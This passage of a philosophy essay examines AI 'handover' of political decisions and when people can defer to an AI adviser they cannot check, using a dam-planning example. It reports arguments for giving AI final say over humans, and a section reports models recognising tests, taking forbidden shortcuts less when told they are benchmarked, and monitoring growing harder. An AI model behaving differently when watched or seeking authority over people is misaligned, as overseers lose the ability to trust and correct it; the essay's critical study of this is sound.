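Others defend democracy as part of social equality. Giving some people more power suggests that they are inherently wiser or that their interests matter more. Lechterman doubts that this objection applies to the algocrat, because it isn't a person. It doesn't live among its subjects, demand privileges or look down on them, and nobody disputes that it is cleverer. He says only that the egalitarian argument "may" fail, and his caution seems right. Rost cites the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways that they can recognize. Even if the algocrat gave the residents of a flooded village equal consideration, they might have no way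 to tell. And if a few people own or maintain the algocrat, some people again have more power than others.

Lechterman thinks that even with good laws and no hierarchy, citizens would reasonably feel alienated from the world the laws created, because they would not have made those laws. A vote lets people see that world as partly their own work. This benefit is closer to joint authorship than to what Enoch calls non-alienation, which the algocrat might well provide. Lechterman admits that it is unclear how much joint authorship matters, and that many people might give it up in return for much less injustice. The defence is also weaker for anyone who doubts that citizens make their own laws now.

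### The 2026 case for handover

The algocrat is a thought experiment, but some people want to bring about something like it. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for eventually giving AI systems the final say over most high-stakes decisions, a step now usually called handover. Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the pseudonymous essay in June as a personal guest post. Bentham's Bulldog wants to hand over only to systems that think carefully about ethics and change their values in response, because systems that preserved today's values forever would also preserve today's moral mistakes. Earlier societies all made terrible ones, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception.

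The first of the case's three grounds is virtue. Evolution did not aim to make people good, whereas developers build AI systems with moral aims in mind, so Bentham's Bulldog sees much less of a limit on how honest or compassionate these systems could become. But it would be hard to tell whether a system had good motives or behaved well only because people could still switch it off. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this and wants strong evidence before any handover, either from good behaviour when a system had a real opportunity to misbehave or from research that can identify its motives. Bentham's Bulldog also offers the reassurance that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved the problem or be dead, and guesses that the answer will come much sooner. But if the answer comes through people's deaths, it will be too late for them to act on it.

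The argument from competence is that superintelligence will create decisions too hard for people, such as how to divide the resources of space or stop small groups from threatening whole civilizations. Bentham's Bulldog sees little use in a human veto over such decisions. If AI systems usually judge better, people who overrule them will usually be wrong, like an amateur with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison works because Carlsen and the amateur agree on what counts as winning. But a woman who votes against a dam because it would flood her parents' graves can do so without thinking the adviser has miscalculated anything.

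Bentham's Bulldog would say that AI systems could judge that sort of thing better too. But the essay concedes that ethics is harder to verify than many other subjects, and METR found current models worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One of the essay's examples also seems to count against its argument. An AI system might recommend drastic action to reduce the suffering of wild animals, and people would probably ignore the advice. Bentham's Bulldog treats this as a reason to take the decision away from them, but on Estlund's view, reasonable people are rejecting the justification for the power that somebody wants to use over them.

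The remaining argument is that technology may advance too quickly for people to respond in time, and waiting for them could be disastrous. This is convincing for some decisions, such as whether to open spillway gates when a flood is minutes away. But the legislature can decide in advance when the gates should open and leave the rest to a machine, without giving it any say over where people live. People also have some control over the pace of AI development. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote with the company in November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

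In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that companies have a workable plan of this kind. He dislikes handover but finds every alternative he has seen either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. If he is right, speed gives people a reason to choose between handover and restraint, but doesn't show that they should choose handover.

### Conditions that somebody has to judge

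Bentham's Bulldog does not want to put today's systems in charge. Before people hand over most critical decisions, the systems should meet six conditions:

- alignment, meaning strong evidence that they have no hidden schemes;
- philosophical aptitude, including an interest in moral truth and some views that people don't share;
- no lock-in, so that they remain willing to revise their values;
- coherence, meaning stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which current systems lack;
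- intelligence, which has to be immensely greater than people's before they take over most decisions;
- a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make the big decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

These conditions are sensible, and the dam adviser would fail several of them. It is clever and has a good record in engineering, but nobody has tested how well it does philosophy. It is harder to settle who decides whether a system has passed. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best people. But if a citizen can reasonably doubt the judgment of economists, they can surely doubt that of philosophers too.

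There may also be no single moment to apply the test. Bentham's Bulldog expects even a gradual handover to involve some distinct steps, such as giving AI systems control of the legal system. Rost describes a process without any such step, in which a legislature sees that a system has done well in one area and gives it another, and later another. Each decision is sensible and democratic, but at the end the legislature has very little left to decide.

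### Who would lose the vote

Bentham's Bulldog gives several replies to the complaint that handover would disenfranchise people. One is that AI systems with better moral judgment would let people decide things for themselves if that were best. Perhaps they would, but people would then govern themselves only with the AI systems' permission, which republicans like Pettit see as the position of a slave with a kind master.

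Another reply is that the alternative to handover could disenfranchise far more beings. Bentham's Bulldog expects nearly all future minds to be digital, and thinks people may well ignore their interests. On this view, giving digital minds political rights would be fair, and would also lead to handover because they would eventually outnumber everyone else. If such minds can suffer, this is a serious argument for giving them a say. But it rests on the fact that laws would affect them, whether or not they are wise, so someone could accept it and still deny that the better judge should decide.

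Bentham's Bulldog also proposes a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system and AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Most people would probably find this much less alarming. But it gives up much of the original argument, because people would still govern the only place where anyone currently lives, and would make worse decisions there than AI systems could.

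The essay's more general reply is that voting may be valuable only for its results. People already elect representatives instead of deciding everything themselves, they don't let children vote, and nobody thinks the public must vote on which cancer treatments to develop. These comparisons leave out that voters can remove their representatives, children grow up, and patients can refuse a treatment. Bentham's Bulldog says only that the view seems plausible, but anyone who holds it has already accepted the premise that, according to Lechterman, leads to the algocrat.

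The argument from numbers is the hardest to dismiss. Bentham's Bulldog estimates that handover could greatly benefit billions of beings for each person it disenfranchised, and most people would give up a vote to save a continent. If the estimate were well supported, it would be hard to insist on the vote. But it assumes that enormous numbers of digital minds will exist, that they will have experiences, and that AI systems will treat them better than people would. The quality of the evidence for the number matters a great deal, because the same reasoning would justify taking away any right if the number were large enough.

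### The dispute of November 2026

By late 2026 the argument had spread well beyond philosophy. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports an October lecture by Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He said the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which machines take increasing control of governments and companies, because people thought it was inevitable, not because they agreed it was good. Ball published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026) on 18 November, noting that the views were his own.

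Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, had described the same mood a week earlier. Teslo quotes an unnamed person building AI at a large company who did not want people to lose control permanently but could see no other option. Others do want to hand over control. Teslo cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that, and what role the consent of most of humanity would play. The question of consent would remain even if the AI were perfect. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports that Teslo also put support for handover at 30 to 40% of the AI safety community, but that is one person's estimate, not a survey.

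On 25 November, Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), whose main claims about Anthropic came from unnamed people. They said that many at the company think humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that executives elsewhere were increasingly pushing back. People familiar with internal discussions said that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will safely hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should.

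Mills also cites public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview with the *New York Times*, Amodei said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often publicly advocated human control and that the company trains its AI system, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

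The rival executives spoke on the record but did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Castro (2026) in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He thought the Axios report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control for commercial and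 political advantage without changing much about what they build. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its reporting. Castro also reports that Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month, and notes that this closely resembles Amodei's stated position.

Observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei. Mowshowitz calls the Axios framing uncharitable at best, since people already leave some decisions to AI systems, and finds Amodei's reply consistent with his earlier public statements. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and cites more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Amodei knows best what he meant, but his denial cannot show what unnamed employees believe. The denial also addresses the headline about free will more directly than the narrower claim that people should give up *some*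 decision-making power.

None of the executives in the dispute publicly defends letting AI systems govern, so a lot depends on what counts as governing rather than completing a task. The distinction is easy to make for a self-driving car, but the dam plan involves both. The adviser completed a task when it calculated how much water the spillway must carry, and it governed when it chose whose homes the reservoir would flood, but nobody can separate the two in its design. A legislature that refuses to let the adviser govern must still decide how far to trust what the adviser tells it.

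## When it is reasonable to defer to an adviser you cannot check

People hold most of their beliefs about medicine, machines and the climate because someone told them. Deference means accepting a judgment because of who gave it, without assessing the reasons for it. Many philosophers have distrusted it, and Kant made thinking for oneself one of his three rules for avoiding error. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that anyone who always followed this rule would hold cruder and less rational beliefs than someone who deferred to experts. If he is right, voting for a dam plan they can't follow does not by itself make the legislators unreasonable.

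Hardwig believes relativity physics, but he can't read the articles that support it, and he doubts he could ever learn to because he struggled with first-year calculus. He thinks his belief is still rational, because he has good reasons to believe that physicists have good reasons for theirs. On his view, a layperson's belief can be rational in this way even if they could never carry out the inquiry, assess the evidence or understand it. Anyone who denies this has to accept that people's beliefs become less rational as their society learns more, since there is more relevant evidence they haven't seen.

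A layperson's reasons for deferring are about the expert, not the subject, so someone in the chain must have the actual evidence. Hardwig also thinks that laypeople may raise objections but must let the experts judge them, even if the objections still seem good to the people who raised them. But he allows people to refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He thinks a layperson should suspend judgment or admit to choosing on some other basis if the best experts disagree, and that rational deference is impossible if nobody can tell who the experts are.

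Bias matters more to laypeople than to an expert's colleagues, who can test the expert's arguments and detect the bias. The dam adviser has no colleagues who could do this. Hardwig describes a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained. But somebody understood each part of the experiment, which is not true of the dam plan.

Laypeople also find it harder to get good reasons to believe that an AI adviser has good reasons for its advice. For Hardwig, an expert is someone who has carried out a long and systematic inquiry, and laypeople can often find out whether a person has done that. They can find out that an AI system ran for six weeks, but they can learn little from that about whether it used the time well, so they need other evidence that it is reliable.

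### Arguments and credentials

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could be justified in trusting one expert over a rival without becoming an expert too. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give for their views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including degrees and licences;
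- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

The adviser's arguments are not much help. Goldman describes two ways an argument can justify a novice's belief. The novice may see that the premises are true and support the conclusion, but a reasoning gap rules this out for the dam. Otherwise, the novice can judge how the experts perform against each other. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more.

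The adviser would very likely win such a debate against any engineer in the country, but an adviser so far ahead could win with a bad plan too. The legislature already knows that the adviser is better at engineering than its engineers, and after the debate it still wouldn't know whether this plan is right. A debate between two AI systems would be more even, but the legislators would have to score rebuttals they couldn't follow. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of expertise because skilled debaters can produce them without expertise. AI systems answer quickly and smoothly whether or not they are right, and people can find an explanation persuasive when it is wrong.

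Credentials also lose most of their value. According to Goldman, a licence means that established experts believe someone has mastered their methods and knows the facts they consider fundamental. The adviser could pass every engineering exam, which would show examiners that it knows what they know, but they have no way to test methods that only the adviser has.

Goldman does think trust can spread from experts whose success people have checked to the people those experts train or recommend. A recommendation from an older AI system with a long record might similarly help people judge whether to trust a newer one. But that inference depends on the two systems having similar knowledge and methods, and a company may have released the newer one because its methods are better. The same problem arises each time the company updates the dam adviser, since the 300 correct answers came from the earlier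 version.

### Who profits from the advice

Evidence about an adviser's interests remains much more usable, because people can collect it without understanding the adviser's subject. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knew no oncology could use those figures to decide which reports to trust.

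The legislature can find out who owns the adviser, who writes its instructions and who will get the building contract. If the owner also sells concrete, the legislature has good reason to suspect a plan that needs a lot of it. Finding no conflict of interest is less informative, because an AI system may have picked up a tendency in training that nobody intended and nobody profits from. Looking into financial interests will not reveal it. Goldman notes that novices have similar trouble detecting a bias shared by a whole discipline of human experts, because the people they would ask have the same bias.

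### When two advisers agree

Suppose the legislature asks a second AI system about the plan, and it agrees that the dam will hold. This should make the members no more confident if the second system would have agreed with whatever the first one said. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence for his opinion, even if he is usually right and they are therefore usually right too.

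A second adviser doesn't have to be this slavish to be useless. If it goes along with the first 80% of the time, and is just as likely to do so when the first is wrong as when it is right, its agreement is still worth nothing. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. When advisers X and Y both call the dam safe, a member should multiply the odds that it is safe by

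When two advisers, X and Y, both say that something is safe, the odds that it is safe are multiplied by [P(X says safe | safe) / P(X says safe | unsafe)] × [P(Y says safe | X does, safe) / P(Y says safe | X does, unsafe)]. The second ratio measures how much evidence Y's answer adds once X's is known.

The second fraction measures what Y adds. It equals 1 if Y just follows the guru, and it is above 1 only if Y would sometimes have caught X's mistake.

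For example, suppose each of two advisers is wrong about 5% of designs, whether the design is safe or not. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong 0.05² + 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 3.1% of the time, over twelve times as often.

| How the advisers' errors are related | Both wrong | They disagree | If both say "safe", multiply the odds of safety by |
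|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25% | 9.5% | 361 |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 3.1% | 3.8% | 30 |
| One copies the other | 5% | Never | 19 |

A single adviser would multiply the odds by 19, so a second opinion adds a lot if it is independent but little if the correlation is 0.6. The advisers also disagree less often as the correlation rises, so a committee that consults two very similar systems will hear them agree nearly every time and may be wrongly reassured.

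The 0.6 figure is only an illustration, and the legislature would find it hard to measure the real correlation. It could count how often the two systems make the same mistakes on questions that people can check, but the correlation might be higher on questions that people can't check. Goldman describes two ways for a second opinion to be at least partly independent. The second expert can reach the conclusion by a separate route, as a second eyewitness does, or can examine the first expert's reasons and look for objections the first never considered. The legislature should therefore choose a second system that another company trained on different data, and give it the raw survey readings before it sees the first system's plan. Even then, the two systems may have learned from much the same text, just as experts in the same field, Goldman points out, have very often learned from the same people.

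### How much 300 correct answers prove

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can use one because some answers that only experts can judge at first become easy for anyone to check later. In 2000, only an astronomer could work out whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that the machine works again after a repair. If an expert keeps getting such things right, when each had thousands of possible answers, luck is a poor explanation.

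This kind of evidence does not require the adviser to have human peers, so it seems ideal for the dam. If the adviser's errors are independent, its 300 correct answers put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on its error rate. For any perfect record, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions. Lowering it to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 correct answers in a row, and lowering it to one in a million would take about three million.

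An error rate of 1% per answer may also be much worse than it sounds when a plan depends on many answers. If the dam plan depends on 200 separate judgments, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If each had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, it would be about 18%. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, and good designs include safety margins to allow for them. But it would be a serious mistake to conclude from "99% reliable" that the plan is 99% likely to be sound.

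The bound applies only to questions people can check, like the 300. Another 3,000 such questions would lower the bound but might leave the members no wiser about the dam. A track record therefore seems useless where they need it most.

Goldman's eclipse example suggests a partial remedy, because advice that nobody can check may imply predictions that people can soon check. If the adviser's model of the valley is right, it should predict what ten new boreholes will show, or how far the river will rise after the next heavy rain. The legislature could ask for these predictions before the vote and pay for the drilling. If no engineer could have made the predictions and they all come true, the members have evidence that the adviser is reliable about this valley as well as about engineering in general, but they still have no evidence that it is reliable about the flood that comes once in five hundred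 years.

### Advisers that can tell when people are checking

The calculations so far depend on the adviser working the same way whether or not people can check its answers. It can't fake the ability to answer 300 hard questions, but it might use that ability honestly only when it expects someone to check. Its record is therefore weaker evidence about its unchecked answers if it can tell when it is being tested.

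Current AI systems can often tell when they are being tested. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic looked for signs inside its model Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model treated a situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. Strong signs appeared in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

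A small experiment in the same month suggests that the effect can be large. In peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers only one task, and peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative.

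OpenAI researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested did not significantly change its results, but telling it the test's purpose changed them a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that models did badly in tests partly because they had guessed the purpose wrongly.

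This is good news for anyone who feared that models behave well only in tests, but it also means that a test score partly measures the model's prediction of what its testers wanted. For the dam, whether the adviser can recognize an official test may matter less than whether it can tell which answers people can check. An adviser that knows far more engineering than the legislature's engineers could probably also identify the limits of their knowledge.

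People could try to make up for this by watching the adviser at work. Developers typically have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. However, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute draws on its pre-release tests of models to warn that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The legislature could instead ask some questions that seem uncheckable but that its engineers have secretly settled, perhaps by digging. If the adviser answers those honestly too, its record becomes evidence of honesty as well as ability.

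### How much of their own judgment people should keep

Suppose the adviser passes all these tests and the legislature's engineers still have a bad feeling about the design. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines a view called "AI preemptionism", which implies that this feeling should count for nothing. It holds that when an AI system is a recognized authority on a subject, its answer should replace the user's own reasons, not be added to them. The argument is that if the system is right more often than you are, you will be right less often by mixing your opinion with its answer than by accepting its answer alone.

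Lange objects that even a very accurate system can miss something the user knows, and that people who see it succeed will be tempted to assume it has considered everything. Human experts hesitate, contradict themselves or break the rules of their field, which gives outsiders some warning that they may be wrong, but AI systems often give no such warning. If a doctor abandons her own reasoning for a diagnosis that comes without reasons, she has no way to notice a mistake.

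He proposes that people should treat the system's answer as one weighty reason among others. By default they defer, but they should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A human expert or another AI system of comparable reliability disagrees.
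4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange argues that spotting the cases where people should not defer to an AI is a skilled job. Doctors and engineers have to keep their expertise to do it, so they are less likely to lose it. Because somebody has to do this job, there is also a reason for human control that does not depend on morality or politics. Lange expects few AI systems to meet the standard for deference, though some narrow tools for reading medical scans come close.

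The difference from preemptionism can be small in practice. Suppose the adviser is right about 99% of designs and the engineers about 70%, their errors are independent, and a design is as likely to be safe as not before anyone gives an opinion. If the adviser says the dam is safe and the engineers say it isn't, the odds that it is safe are 99/1 × 30/70, or about 42 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. Taking the engineers' opinion into account therefore lowers the members' confidence by about one percentage point, from the 99% they would have if they relied on the adviser alone.

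But suppose the engineers point out that nobody has tested the adviser on valleys with this kind of rock, and the members decide that the adviser is right about such cases only 80% of the time. The same calculation then gives 63%, and few people would want to live below that dam. So the engineers are much more useful looking for reasons to doubt that the adviser's record applies to a case than voting on the design. This is the best argument for Lange's four exceptions, and even someone who thinks the adviser's judgment should otherwise replace everyone else's could accept it.

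The exceptions are harder to apply to an adviser without peers. If no system or person is comparably reliable, the third cannot apply. The fourth requires people to guess what a far better mind has overlooked. Sometimes they can, as when a farmer knows about a spring that isn't on any map. Lange suggests that users give the system such information and ask for a new assessment. This is sensible, but they then have to trust its judgment of how much the spring matters. The first exception clearly applies to the dam, because the adviser's validated area is engineering and the plan also decides who has to move.

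### Three ways of deferring blindly

Up to now, the problem has been whether the adviser is right. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks that citizens who only ask this have left out something that matters to self-government. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, distinguishes three ways in which deference can be blind:

- It is *informationally* blind if people know nothing about the issue.
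- It is *reflectively* blind if they have no reason at all to defer to this particular adviser.
- It is *politically* blind if they have no reason to expect the adviser's decisions to match those they would make themselves, given the relevant information and their own interests, values and aims.

A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers in a politically blind way, because the winner might do anything. Lafont accepts that citizens may not know the details, so long as they have some reason to expect decisions they would endorse. But she holds that such blind deference is incompatible with self-government, even when people choose it freely and for good reasons. Citizens who authorized a dictator would not live in a democracy merely because they could later withdraw their consent.

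Lafont argues that citizens must be able to endorse even good laws because politics, unlike science, ends in coercion. Scientists can ignore a discredited view and get to the truth faster. But a majority that is about to force a law on other people owes them reasons that address their actual concerns, even if it thinks those concerns are mistaken, because they have an equal right to make the law. Lafont compares this to a mother who rightly forbids her son to text while driving. She still has to answer his objections if he is to follow the rule of his own accord rather than just obey. The members of the legislature also owe the 20,000 residents such reasons, but can't give them if they don't have them.

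The political theorist Robert Goodin raised a difficult objection to Lafont's view. Suppose citizens care above all that political decisions are correct, and they defer to majority votes because they think majorities are most likely to be right. Aren't they then getting what they value? Lafont replies that nobody can make a decision their own without knowing how it fits with the rest of what they believe. For example, someone might allow the gene editing of human embryos because they think it is harmless, or because they think its benefits outweigh its risks. These reasons have different implications for other questions, so a person who knows only that the decision is correct doesn't know what else it commits them to.

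This reply works much better for some parts of the dam plan than for others. The reason the spillway is forty metres wide hardly affects anyone's view of the world. The reason for choosing the site can matter much more. If the adviser chose it because the rock there is sound, the choice has few implications for anyone else. But if it chose the site because the villages there are the cheapest to move, every poor village in the country has reason to worry about the next dam. Residents who hear only that the site is correct can't tell which policy they have accepted.

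Lafont accepts the obvious criticism that no large society could do without deference, since nobody has time to form a considered opinion on every law. She doesn't object to representatives or delegation, and part of the dispute is over what "blind" deference means. As she describes it, Goodin and another critic, Jane Mansbridge, call deference more or less blind whenever people lack direct control. She uses "blind" only for the extreme case, in which people have no reason to expect decisions they would agree with. In *A militant defence of democracy* (Lafont 2020), she adds that citizens' scientific ignorance doesn't prevent a decision from being democratically legitimate if the priorities behind it are their own.

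Herzog, in *Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy*, thinks deference is harder than this suggests. She agrees that people who defer to technical experts don't do so blindly, because they can point to the experts' greater knowledge. But it is hard to recognize the real experts and to know what to do when they disagree. One of her examples, expensive precautions that might prevent a disaster in extreme weather, is similar to the dam. Companies have paid for contrary expert opinions to make citizens doubt the dangers of tobacco and of global warming. A company with a stake in the old dam could do the same by using a rival AI system to criticize the new plan, leaving the legislature with two arguments it couldn't follow.

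Lafont's test has a further problem. If an adviser could predict extremely well what citizens would choose after careful thought, people who knew this would have a reason to expect decisions they would endorse. Their deference would not be politically blind, even if they never thought about politics again. Lafont's point about making decisions one's own suggests that she would not call this self-government. Lovett and Zuehl certainly would not, because they think authorship depends on what people actually intend. It seems best to treat avoiding political blindness as necessary for self-government but not sufficient.

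### Deferring on the dam

Whether it is reasonable to act on the plan depends partly on the alternative. Suppose the legislature's engineers, using methods they understand, estimate that the old dam has a 20% chance of failing within thirty years. A new dam with a 5% chance of a serious flaw would be much safer, even if the 5% is quite uncertain. But if the old dam can safely stand for another five years, the members would be foolish not to spend some of that time on boreholes and an independent review.

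If both gave good results, they could justify trusting the adviser's claim that the new dam will hold. They would still not know the reasons, but they would have independent evidence that the adviser is reliable on this sort of question, and they would know what sort of discovery should change their minds. If they relied only on the 300 answers and the adviser's own explanation, they would be assuming that the record applies to the new dam, which it may not.

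The claim that no other design would spare the villages is harder to trust, because the members cannot confirm it by drilling a borehole. They have to rely mainly on what they know about who controls the adviser, and on whether an independent system finds an alternative when asked to look for one.

Deferring on the choice of villages would be politically blind, because none of the 300 questions was about what the residents value. The members have no reason to expect that the adviser weighed graves, farmland and the burden of moving as the residents would. The legislature could try to change this by settling the priorities first and asking the adviser for a plan that follows them. It would then defer only on how to achieve what people had already chosen, provided they could say what they wanted before seeing what they would have to give up for it.

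## Whether people can choose the ends and leave the means to advisers

A legislature that sets the priorities for the dam and leaves the engineering to its adviser would be following a plan the philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed for democracy in general. In *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens* (2012), he argues that citizens are "in the driver's seat" as long as they choose their society's basic aims. Politicians, officials and experts then work out how to achieve those aims. He counts as aims everything people value for its own sake, the limits they put on what the state may do, and the trade-offs between conflicting values. "A safe valley" is therefore only part of an aim, because citizens would also have to decide how many homes they would give up for how much safety.

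Christiano thinks citizens lack expertise because they have jobs and families, not because they are stupid. Even a physicist is a layperson about economics. But people come to understand their own interests and values just by living, which doesn't teach them soil mechanics. They also have more at stake in the choice of aims than in the choice of theories, because a choice of aims is much more likely than a social science theory to reflect the interests of the class that produced it. So Christiano wants everyone to have an equal vote on aims, and sees no need for a vote on theories.

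### What keeps citizens in charge

All this depends on the rest of the system faithfully pursuing the aims that citizens chose, which Christiano admits is "a very big if". Officials might pursue their own aims, or ignore the best available science. He describes four mechanisms that can keep them in line:

- solidarity, when experts share a background or political aims with the people they work for;
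- overlapping understanding, when an economist can explain a theory to a policy analyst, who explains most of it to a politician or journalist, who explains some of it to the public;
- competition, since rival parties have their own experts, who are glad to point out mistakes;
- sanctions, from a scientist's loss of reputation to a party's loss of an election.

With these in place, expert opinion filters out theories that have no substantial support among experts, and politicians may act on any that remain. A minister need not know why experts rejected the others, or even have a good reason for preferring one acceptable theory to another. Christiano thinks the decision can still be legitimate, because the minister's choices stay within the limits of the best science even though the minister doesn't understand it.

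Christiano originally thought it was enough for the system to pursue citizens' aims, whether or not they could tell that it did. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, objected that citizens would then be trusting the experts blindly, and that they need evidence that the mechanisms work. Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, agreed that citizens must have reasonable confidence that the system is pursuing their aims, and be able to respond when something undermines that confidence. He thinks the same four mechanisms can provide this. If a party relies on discredited science, its rivals will object publicly, and citizens can notice the objection without understanding the science.

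These mechanisms work less well for the dam. The chain of explanation stops at the adviser, because no engineer understands enough of its reasoning to pass it on. If engineers act as a filter by rejecting every plan they can't follow, the legislature loses the benefit of an adviser that outthinks them, and if they approve plans because of the adviser's record, they aren't filtering anything. Competition and sanctions work better, since a rival company would want to expose a flaw and the legislature could cancel the contract. But when hardly anyone could detect a flaw, the absence of reported flaws is little reassurance.

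### The values in the word "safe"

Even a perfectly faithful adviser may have to make choices about values while working out the means. Suppose heavy rain is filling a reservoir, and the adviser puts the chance that the dam will fail this week at 5%. Evacuating everyone below it would cost 10 million, and a failure without an evacuation would cost 500 million. If evacuating prevents that whole loss, it is worth doing whenever the chance of failure is above 2%, because 2% of 500 million is 10 million. At 5% the expected loss is 25 million, so people should leave.

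But the 10 million may cover only buses, shelters and lost wages. If people put the total harm of displacement at 50 million, because they hate leaving their animals and travel is dangerous for their elderly relatives, the threshold rises to 10% and they should stay. An adviser that reports only "safe" or "unsafe" has chosen between these two valuations, and people may not notice because "safe" sounds like an engineering finding.

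The 500 million depends on values too. Suppose 400 million of it represents 40 deaths, valued at 10 million each. Someone who valued each life at 25 million would put the total loss at 1.1 billion, and evacuation would be worthwhile again.

| Cost of evacuating | Loss if the dam fails and nobody has left | Evacuate if the chance of failure is above | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 500 million | 2% | Leave |
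| 50 million | 500 million | 10% | Stay |
| 50 million | 1.1 billion | 4.5% | Leave |

Philosophers of science call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, "inductive risk". Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, used this risk to argue that scientists can't avoid value judgments. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. According to *Inductive Risk*, the philosopher Heather Douglas goes further and holds that social values belong at the core of science, even in ideal scientific reasoning.

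The best-known reply is Richard Jeffrey's. He argued that scientists should state probabilities and let others decide what to do, and that it is not their job to accept or reject hypotheses. This works well for the evacuation, because if the adviser gives a probability of 5%, people can apply whatever threshold fits their own values.

However, the adviser may have had to make similar choices to arrive at 5%. Suppose an old survey shows a crack in the dam that may be a measuring error. The adviser treated it as an error, but if the crack is real, the chance of failure is 12%. Deciding how much evidence it takes to dismiss the crack requires judging which mistake would be worse. *Inductive Risk* mentions another response, that experts can make their claims conditional. The adviser could report a 5% chance of failure if the crack is an error and a 12% chance if it is real. That works well for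 one crack, but if a plan depends on 200 such judgments, nobody could read all the combinations. People would have to ask for only the assumptions that could change the recommendation, and trust the adviser to find them.

In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that if experts' advice contains judgments about values and uncertainty, a democracy needs ways for citizens to scrutinize the advice and shouldn't treat it as neutral. This is compatible with Christiano's view, since he already treats trade-offs as part of the aims that citizens choose. But it makes his division of labour much more work for citizens, who can't state their aims just once because new trade-offs will keep turning up in the engineering.

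### Whoever words the question

Even an adviser that brings every important trade-off to the people has to choose how to describe each one. "The dam has a 5% chance of failing" and "the dam has a 95% chance of holding" contain the same information, but people may well respond to them differently. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

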